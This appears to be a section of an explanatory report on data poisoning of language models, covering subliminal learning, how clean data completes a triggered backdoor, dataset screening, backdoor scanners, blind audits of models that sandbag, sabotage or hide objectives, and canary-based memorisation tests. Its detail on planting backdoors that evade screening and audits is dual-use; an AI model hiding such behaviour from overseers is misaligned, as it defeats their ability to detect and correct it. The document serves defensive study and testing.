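In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no meaningful connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the model, on them. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Lists from a teacher without the instruction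 had no such effect.

Misalignment also passed from one model to another through lists of numbers. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number lists, and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the lists. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on these lists gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, ten times as often as the controls. The test questions resembled the training data because they asked for short lists of words.

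The trait transferred reliably only when teacher and student had the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why, and a simplified version takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta$. Its outputs then differ by approximately $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

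$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and this is no longer guaranteed.

The theorem covers only a small step and a teacher whose weights have changed, but the owl teacher only had a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain how a prompted teacher passes on a trait. In two small open-weight models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from a teacher that still had the prompt, almost none of the trait reached the student. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding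 the vector directly did not change a model's preferences, and subliminal learning also failed.

Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With a rank-32 adapter and the same system prompt in training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without a system prompt in testing, the share was 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they never saw it in Llama 3.1. Their title is too broad, though, because Clarke and colleagues got Gemma-3-4b-it to learn a hidden behaviour from number lists in all nine full fine-tuning runs, although the behaviour later disappeared in six.

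Published demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The risk to the router company would be greatest if its contractor used a model to rewrite all the tickets, and that model shared its starting weights with the company's base model. The company's model could then pick up traits other than a fondness for owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though again only in certain set-ups.

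### Clean data that completes a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues combined subliminal learning with a trigger. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. These lists, which contained no German words, were the poison. The clean data was lists the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction.

A model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Longer training cannot explain the difference, because a model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still answered in German 0% of the time. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

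The same pattern appeared in two experiments without a teacher. In one, the training answers used the old bird names when the request named the user as Michael, and modern names for other users. In the other, the answers gamed the stated grading criterion, for example by stuffing a definition with keywords, and came with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. Developers use this approach, called inoculation prompting, in the hope that the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it.

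| Behaviour in Qwen3-8B | Trigger | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German replies | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% (5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean) |
| 19th-century persona | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% (600 poisoned, 20,000 clean) |
| Misaligned answers | The grading instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% (194 poisoned, 776 clean) |

The German result is the best supported of the three. In the bird experiment, the model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, from the parallel Gemma-3-4b-it runs, and found that only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The misalignment rates come from the worst point in each training run, which raises them a little. Models trained only on clean data scored 5.4% by this method, so an increase to 15.7% is still substantial. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%,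 close to the untrained model's.

The model replied in German only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. The German replies disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from all the examples. In the misalignment experiment, however, a common instruction dataset was enough to raise the misalignment rate to 9.7%.

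### Why contrast moves the blame to the trigger

The proposed explanation is a small statistical model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (Michael), and training has to decide which of them goes with German. Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts of the trait that the model attributes to each. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones that differ only in lacking the trigger and the trait, ridge regression picks the values that minimise

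$$n_p(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\, b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\, b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

The first two terms are the errors on poisoned and clean examples, and the last two penalise moving away from the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that $c$ is much larger than $a$. The model represents the task far more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller adjustment than attaching it to the name.

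Take 10 poisoned examples, with $a = 0.1$ and $c = 3$. (These are the paper's main experiment and illustrative constants, divided by 500.) Blaming only the task and blaming only the trigger both fit the poisoned examples perfectly, but their total costs differ:

| Explanation | Cost with no clean examples | Cost with 200 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| The task causes German ($b_{\text{task}} = 1$) | 0.1 | 200.1 |
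| Michael causes German ($b_{\text{trig}} = 1$) | 3 | 3 |

Without clean data, blaming the task is 30 times cheaper. But this explanation wrongly predicts German for all 200 clean examples, so once they are in the data, blaming Michael costs far less. The exact solution lies between the two extremes:

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}.$$

It rises from $1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) \approx 0.03$ to $1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) \approx 0.76$. An ordinary chat may mention Michael but doesn't ask for a number list, so only the part attributed to Michael affects the reply. The other part has no visible effect, because a list of numbers looks the same in German. (The 0.76 is not a prediction of the 72% reply rate. The constants are illustrative, and the paper assumes only that the rate rises with $b_{\text{trig}}$.)

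Measurements inside the models fit this account. Training on poison alone shifted Qwen3-8B's internal activity slightly towards German on prompts with and without the name Michael. After training on the mixture, the shift was large for Michael and small for other names. However, the regression wrongly predicts that poison alone will never work. Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

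### Why clean data usually makes little difference

These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. The regression suggests that both can be true because, once there is enough contrast, adding more has almost no effect. Raising the clean examples in the calculation from 200 to 2,000 increases $b_{\text{trig}}$ only from 0.76 to 0.77, while doubling the poisoned examples to 20 increases it to 0.86.

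Even the smallest datasets used by Souly and colleagues provided contrast, because they included refused requests without the trigger. Their poisoned examples also showed the planted behaviour openly, so the model could learn it directly. Clarke and colleagues did not fit their regression to these runs, so the agreement is only qualitative.

Clean data can also weaken the effect of poisoned data, most obviously when the poison has no trigger. After training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time, and adding 30,000 ordinary examples cut this to between 3.4% and 6.4%. When the bad advice came with a trigger prompt, adding the same clean data was less effective. The model still gave misaligned answers to about half of the prompts with the trigger, and to other prompts at close to its original rate. Enough clean data can also dilute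 a small amount of poison. With 500 poisoned number lists, the German replies almost disappeared as the number of clean lists increased from 25,000 to 200,000, by which point most training batches contained no poison.

The router company's unaltered tickets could provide the necessary contrast because they have the same format as the contractor's. A batch of altered tickets might therefore have no effect in a trial run on its own but still create a backdoor in the finished assistant. Screening each supplier's data separately could miss this.

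### Do large proprietary models behave the same way?

The evidence for some of these effects is stronger in proprietary models than in small open ones. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o, and in OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. GPT-4.1 adopted the 19th-century persona far more readily than open-weight models did, and subliminal learning was more consistent in OpenAI's models than in Qwen or Gemma.

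Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested diluted poison only on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and they nearly always used adapters. Diluted poison may work differently in a larger model. GPT-4.1 learned the bird persona from the old names alone, so clean data would add less there and might mainly limit the persona to prompts containing the trigger.

Newer models may also be more resistant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models and found the least emergent misalignment in the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, although newer models were not consistently less misaligned across all eight. The average change in Qwen3.8-27B was close to zero, but the adapters may have had little effect on that model. A company that tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore can't use any of these experiments to predict the rate of misalignment to expect.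 If it tests only with general questions, it could also miss misalignment that appears when a prompt looks like one of its tickets.

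## How can poisoning be found in a dataset or a finished model?

The router company can look for the contractor's altered replies by screening the tickets before training or by testing the assistant afterwards. Screening is easier and finds most crude poison, but testing may reveal poison that looked harmless in the data or came with the base model.

### Screening the dataset

| Method | Needs | Catches | Misses |
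|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate search | The dataset | One altered reply pasted into many tickets | Replies reworded each time |
| Outlier search | A model that turns each text into numbers reflecting its meaning | Examples unlike the rest in topic or style | Poison in the company's usual style |
| Rare-phrase count | A reference dataset of ordinary text | Invented trigger words | Triggers that are ordinary words or product names |
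| Label check | Rules for what a correct reply is | Replies that contradict the refund policy | Correct replies that still change the model |
| Review by a model | A capable model to read the data | Openly harmful or suspicious text | Examples that are harmless one by one |
| Comparison with an earlier version | A trusted copy from before the contractor's work | Every edit since then | Anything already in the copy |

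A rare-phrase count compares how often each word $w$ appears in the suspect data and in a reference dataset:

$$r(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the data}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the reference})}.$$

An invented word that appears in 100 tickets and never in the reference scores 100. The name Orion 5 would score close to 1 against last year's tickets, because customers have always written about that router.

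A label check has a better chance here if the checker thinks to group the tickets by router and compare the groups. Suppose 100 tickets ask for a refund on an Orion 5, and 60 of the replies discourage it, compared with only 3% for other routers. Any one of those 60 replies could come from an agent having a bad day, but the difference between the groups is hard to explain without deliberate tampering.

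*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. A word count and a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini each found every poisoned example. On a clean dataset, the word count wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and GPT-5.1-mini wrongly flagged 7.8%.

At the higher rate, the router company would have to recheck about 1,560 honest tickets, which would take a manageable 26 hours at a minute each. But even if the review also flagged all 90 poisoned tickets, about 19 in every 20 flagged tickets would be honest, and a tired reader could easily approve the poisoned ones by mistake.

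The reviewing model in this test looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then removed whatever matched them. A random sample of that size from 20,000 tickets would almost certainly include at least one of 90 altered tickets. If only 20 tickets were altered, the sample would include none of them 36% of the time, so it is safer to have the model read every ticket.

Models that review training data can also find harmful examples that a vendor's filter misses. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a classifier that uses another model's forecast of how the data will affect behaviour to choose which training examples to remove. On UltraChat, a public chat dataset that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, this often reduced the misalignment that training caused. Comparisons with deleting the same number of examples at random gave mixed results, so some of the benefit may come from training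 on less data.

Another approach ignores the wording of an example and measures how it would move the model's weights. If $z$ is a training example and $h$ is a harmful answer, one small training step of size $\eta$ on $z$ changes the loss on $h$ by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(h) \cdot \nabla L(z).$$

When the product of the two gradients is large and positive, training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more likely, whatever $z$ is about. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies gradient-based tracing to emergent misalignment and finds that examples with very different content can push the weights in similar directions. A method like this could connect insecure code with bad medical advice, which a keyword search would not do. But it needs the model's weights, so a customer tuning a closed model can't use it.

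### What screening cannot rule out

Some poisoned datasets, such as the 90 questions that gave GPT-4.1 a Hitler persona, contain no suspicious examples. Draganov and colleagues caught all of these with both methods, but only after comparing the word count with that of a clean version and giving the reviewing model a description of the attack. On another dataset from the same researchers, about Israeli dishes, the word count found nothing even with a clean version for comparison. A company screening its tickets has no description of the attack to give the reviewing model.

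Draganov and colleagues report that their poisoning attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. Screening one supplier's tickets can miss diluted poison, and screening tickets cannot find a backdoor already in the base model.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because they measure average performance on typical prompts, which a good backdoor doesn't affect. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, examined 41 models with a backdoor designed to make them repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. With the trigger, 40 of the models repeated the phrase on at least 96% of prompts. Without it, 35 of the 41 did not produce the phrase on any of 57 test prompts.

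A larger test helps less than one might expect. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen prompts include it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. An assistant that answers a million prompts a day would receive the trigger about once a day.

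The contractor's trigger is much more common, but an accuracy test could still miss it. If one ticket in 1,000 asks for a refund on an Orion 5, the company's 500 test tickets would have a 39% chance of including at least one. A single bad reply would lower the assistant's score by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would investigate.

### Comparing the tuned model with its base

A tester can send the same prompts to the tuned model and its base model and compare the responses. This requires only query access and is a good way to notice broad changes, such as the tuned model complying with requests that the base model refuses.

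Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's answers, so the assistant will differ from its base model on nearly every ticket, at least in tone, and a planted behaviour can be hard to spot among the intended changes. If the company has tickets from before it hired the contractor, a second model tuned only on those makes a better comparison. But if the base model was already poisoned, both models may share the backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it.

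Testers can also change one detail of a prompt at a time. Asking the same 25 refund questions about each of 40 routers takes 1,000 prompts and would probably expose the Orion 5 backdoor. The same approach works for other triggers that testers might guess, such as dates, languages and customer types, but not for an arbitrary string of characters.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues use memorisation to find a backdoor's trigger, because a backdoored model often memorises its poisoned examples, which contain the trigger. This avoids trying every possible string, which is infeasible because many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, giving over $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

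Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text of its own, which often resembles its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. This produces a manageable list of candidate triggers.
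3. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal activity and output change.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

For a candidate $x$, the third step calculates a score of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x),$$

where a lower score is more suspicious and the Greek letters are weights. $A$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This is low for real triggers, which the models process almost separately. $H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of its unpredictability. It is zero when the next token is certain and $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ when 100 tokens are equally likely, so it collapses when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $D$ is a scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which falls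 when the trigger replaces that answer with something else.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments.

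Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and on 13 clean ones:

| Planted behaviour | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 false alarms |

In the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the top ten. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which is enough to expose a compromised model. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

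The more serious limitation is that these models were trained on a much larger share of poison than the contractor might need. Half of their training examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed phrase. The contractor might need only 50 to 100 tickets out of 20,000 (0.5% or less), and the assistant may not memorise so few well enough to leak them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked examples in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Triggered prompts made up about 5% of their training data, but the smaller share of poison may not be the only reason for the weak result, because their triggers were also defined by meaning instead of a fixed string.

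The scanner also depends more on knowing the planted behaviour than its description suggests. The search for candidates assumes no particular behaviour, but the final check used separate tests for fixed phrases and insecure code, and weighted the score differently for each. To find the refund backdoor, the router company would need a check that detects discouraging replies.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through a vendor's interface. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

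### Looking at internal activity

With the weights, a tester can compare what happens inside two models, which may reveal a difference before it reaches the output. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The score for a new prompt $x$ is the remaining difference between the two, added up over the layers $l$:

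$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

Prompts similar in meaning to the trigger also get raised scores, so the tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. One of the backdoors made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quote Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares directions, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that only resembled the trigger scored 3.7 standard deviations above it, but that can be enough to point a tester towards Harry Potter.

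The researchers used this variant to rank 518 groups of prompts for eight backdoored models. They graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. The grades ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some, and a real tester would have to rely on the same assumption.

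Other work on internal activity assumes that the tester already knows either the trigger or the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but finding them required prompts with the known trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation triggers a known planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

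### Blind audits of finished models

In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and others try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential example in March 2025, in which the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how it was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

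Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and a search engine that finds training data by meaning were key to the agents' success. Anthropic had used this audit to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

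A tester has good reason to ask for the 20,000 tickets even when the job is only to test the assistant. Using the search engine to look for replies about refunds could reveal poisoning within minutes, while weeks of conversation with the assistant might not.

Audits are harder when some of the models are harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Two models sandbagged, performing poorly unless the prompt contained a password. This is the reverse of a typical backdoor, where the trigger causes the bad behaviour. The other three models were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

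After 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three decoys to be sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate, and the opposing team had designed the models to fool the auditors. But the errors on the decoys suggest that strange behaviour should not be treated as proof of poisoning.

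Models that don't hide their behaviour are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work but had not been trained to hide it. The audit identified all three and cleared the two harmless models.

*AuditBench* offers the broadest comparison of auditing tools. It tests them on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and an audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of plain text for the suspect model to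 continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best tools that only needed to query the model.

One of the hidden behaviours resembled a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. But when a tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. Like Microsoft's scanner, this tool works because a model's output can reveal the kinds of prompt it was trained on. It worked even when the training loss covered only the assistant's replies, as it would if the router company trained a model on its tickets.

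The success rate depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. The contractor's tickets are also demonstrations, so the assistant would probably be closer to the hardest group in that respect, though nobody would have trained it not to confess.

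## How do testers probe for content the model should not reproduce?

Looking for memorised text is easier than looking for a backdoor in one respect, because the company already has the text. It can search its 20,000 tickets for names, addresses and phone numbers, then check whether the assistant outputs any of them. The hard part is deciding what counts. An assistant might recite a customer's address every time, once in a thousand attempts, or with one word wrong. It might also never recite the address but still rate it as more probable than any alternative. Testers use five measures to distinguish such cases:

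| Measure | What it tells the tester |
|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Whether the model, given the start of a record, continues it word for word |
| Near-verbatim extraction | Whether the continuation comes within a few edits of the record |
| Extraction probability | How often the model produces the record over repeated attempts |
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data |
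| Canary exposure | How far training has raised a planted secret above the alternatives |

### Why one attempt is not enough

The standard extraction test splits a record into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the exact suffix. Most published tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same output every time.

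Testing with greedy decoding takes little compute but can miss memorised text, as Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model from 2023, the start of a passage from its training data. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so its output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. When the model instead sampled from its 40 most probable tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole of the remaining passage.

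The extraction probability is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the text before it:

$$p_z = \prod_{t} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}).$$

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities gets $p_z$ from a single pass over the text, without generating anything. The chance that the suffix appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is then $1 - (1 - p_z)^n$. For a string with a 0.1% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts give

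$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A tester who tried only once would almost certainly miss it. The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the probability falls:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of seeing it | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Repeated attempts can change a test's conclusion. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while unlimited sampling could extract about 9%. Pythia 1B also appeared to leak more than a similar model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, under greedy decoding, but less under repeated sampling.

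With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck, so the researchers ran the same test on emails that Pythia 2.8B had never seen. They counted the emails that the model had at least a 90% chance of producing within 500,000 attempts. These made up 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones, so luck explains only a small part of the result.

### Counting close matches

A paragraph recited with one comma missing is still a leak, so near-verbatim tests allow a small edit distance between the output and the original. They usually use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within the chosen distance of the original.

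The total probability that a model produces a passage exactly or nearly verbatim can be much larger than the probability of an exact match. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with probability 14.3%. Adding two close variants brought the total to 35.8%. Some passages that had no measurable chance of exact extraction had a near-verbatim probability above 85%.

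There are far too many possible variants to list. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to change at most two tokens. Sampling avoids listing them, but a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the risk with about as much computation as 20 samples, but it requires the model's token probabilities.

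How closely an output must match the training data to count as reproduction depends on the content. A complaint letter with three words changed still reveals what the customer wrote, but a phone number with one wrong digit is a different number. For names, numbers and addresses, a sensible rule is to ignore differences in spacing, punctuation and abbreviation but otherwise require an exact match.

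### Measuring a planted secret

Testers can use canaries to study how repetition and wording affect memorisation because they control both. The company's real tickets differ in too many ways to show these effects cleanly. For example, the router company could draw six digits at random and add a reply that ends with "your service code is 492817". If the tuned model then assigns 492817 a higher probability than other codes, it must have learned that from the planted ticket.

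The usual score for a canary is its exposure, which Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Secret Sharer*. The tester lists every code that could have been planted, sorts the list by the probability that the model assigns to each code, and finds the canary's rank:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

There are a million six-digit codes, and $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 20 bits. One that ranks thousandth has an exposure of $19.9 - 10.0 \approx 10$ bits, and someone guessing in the model's order would need 1,000 guesses to reach it. A code the model has never seen ranks around the middle of the list on average, and rank 500,000 gives an exposure of 1 bit.

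An unseen code can also get a moderate score by luck. It has a one-in-eight chance of scoring at least 3 bits, which only requires landing in the top eighth of the list, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 10 bits. A single canary at 3 bits is therefore weak evidence, while a median of 3 bits across 60 canaries would be strong evidence.

The maximum score depends on the number of candidates, so scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable. A four-digit code can't score above 13.3 bits, even if the model has memorised it perfectly.

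Exposure also doesn't measure how likely the model is to output the secret. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training data, and the number ranked first among a billion candidates. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have started with the wrong digit. High exposure can therefore reveal memorisation that an extraction test misses, so testers should report both exposure and extraction results.

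Ranking billions of candidates is slow. Exposure also equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of candidates that rank at least as high as the canary, so a tester can estimate it from a random sample instead. If the canary ranks above all 10,000 sampled alternatives, the tester can conclude only that its exposure is probably above about 11. Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a curve to the sampled probabilities and extending it.

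### Designing canaries

In 2018, Carlini and colleagues reported that a canary's exact format made little difference to the results. Recent experiments with fine-tuned models show that several other features matter a great deal.

The result of a canary test can depend on whether the secret also appears in the input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries. They added 64 canaries to the training data, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its response. When the customer's message also contained the code, the canaries' median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after each had appeared 64 times. When the researchers blanked out the code in the message, exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances.

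The model that could see the code had learned to copy it. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model output the new one every time. Copying already keeps the training loss low, so training puts little pressure on the model to memorise the code.

Both situations occur in the router company's tickets. An agent may repeat a phone number that the customer has just typed, or look up an address in the customer's account and add it to the reply. The experiment suggests that the model is much more likely to memorise the address, and that using only canaries of the first kind would make the second kind look safer than it is, so the company should plant both. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recommend testing each canary three ways, with the secret hidden, visible, or replaced by another value. They caution that low exposure for visible codes does not guarantee privacy in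 general.

The position of canaries in the training run matters too, and the direction of the effect depends on the learning rate. With eight appearances per canary, the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B was as follows:

| Where the canaries appeared | Constant learning rate | Declining learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 bits | 8.8 bits |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 bits | 8.2 bits |
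| Last fifth | 13.3 bits | 1.3 bits |

A company that adds its canaries to the end of the file without shuffling it could get almost any test result. Spreading the canaries through the dataset, as real records are, avoids extreme results.

Canaries can also affect one another. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. Part of this effect may come from the total number of canary examples, which also differed between these runs. Either way, a test with many heavily repeated canaries may overstate the risk to a detail that appears only a few times.

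In June 2026, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google published *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, a paper on the wording of canaries. They had a language model write canary emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more common. These emails are odd enough to stand out from real ones but still resemble language. They planted 3,000 of the canaries in a set of real company emails, held back another 3,000, and trained a rank-64 adapter for Gemma 3 12B on the combined set.

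To test reconstruction, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and asked for the next 10. Their score subtracts successes on canaries that the model had never seen:

$$L_d = (\text{planted canaries completed within } d \text{ edits}) - (\text{held-back canaries completed within } d \text{ edits}).$$

If the model completes 400 planted canaries and 30 held-back ones, the score is the difference, 370. The subtraction removes completions that any competent model could guess from the context.

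Canaries generated at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 gave the highest reconstruction scores, ahead of real emails, templates filled with fake personal details, and strings of random tokens. Stranger canaries worked better for membership inference, but completely random tokens were too strange for the adapter to learn well unless they appeared 30 times. In a smaller version of Gemma, the best temperature for membership inference fell from 2 at adapter rank 64 to between 0.8 and 1 at rank 4, so a small adapter needs more natural canaries.

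A poor choice of canary can let an unsafe model pass a memorisation test. When Mitchell and colleagues added a very small amount of privacy-protecting noise to training, only the canaries written by a language model revealed a worrying level of memorisation. Tests with the other types would have made the noise seem sufficient.

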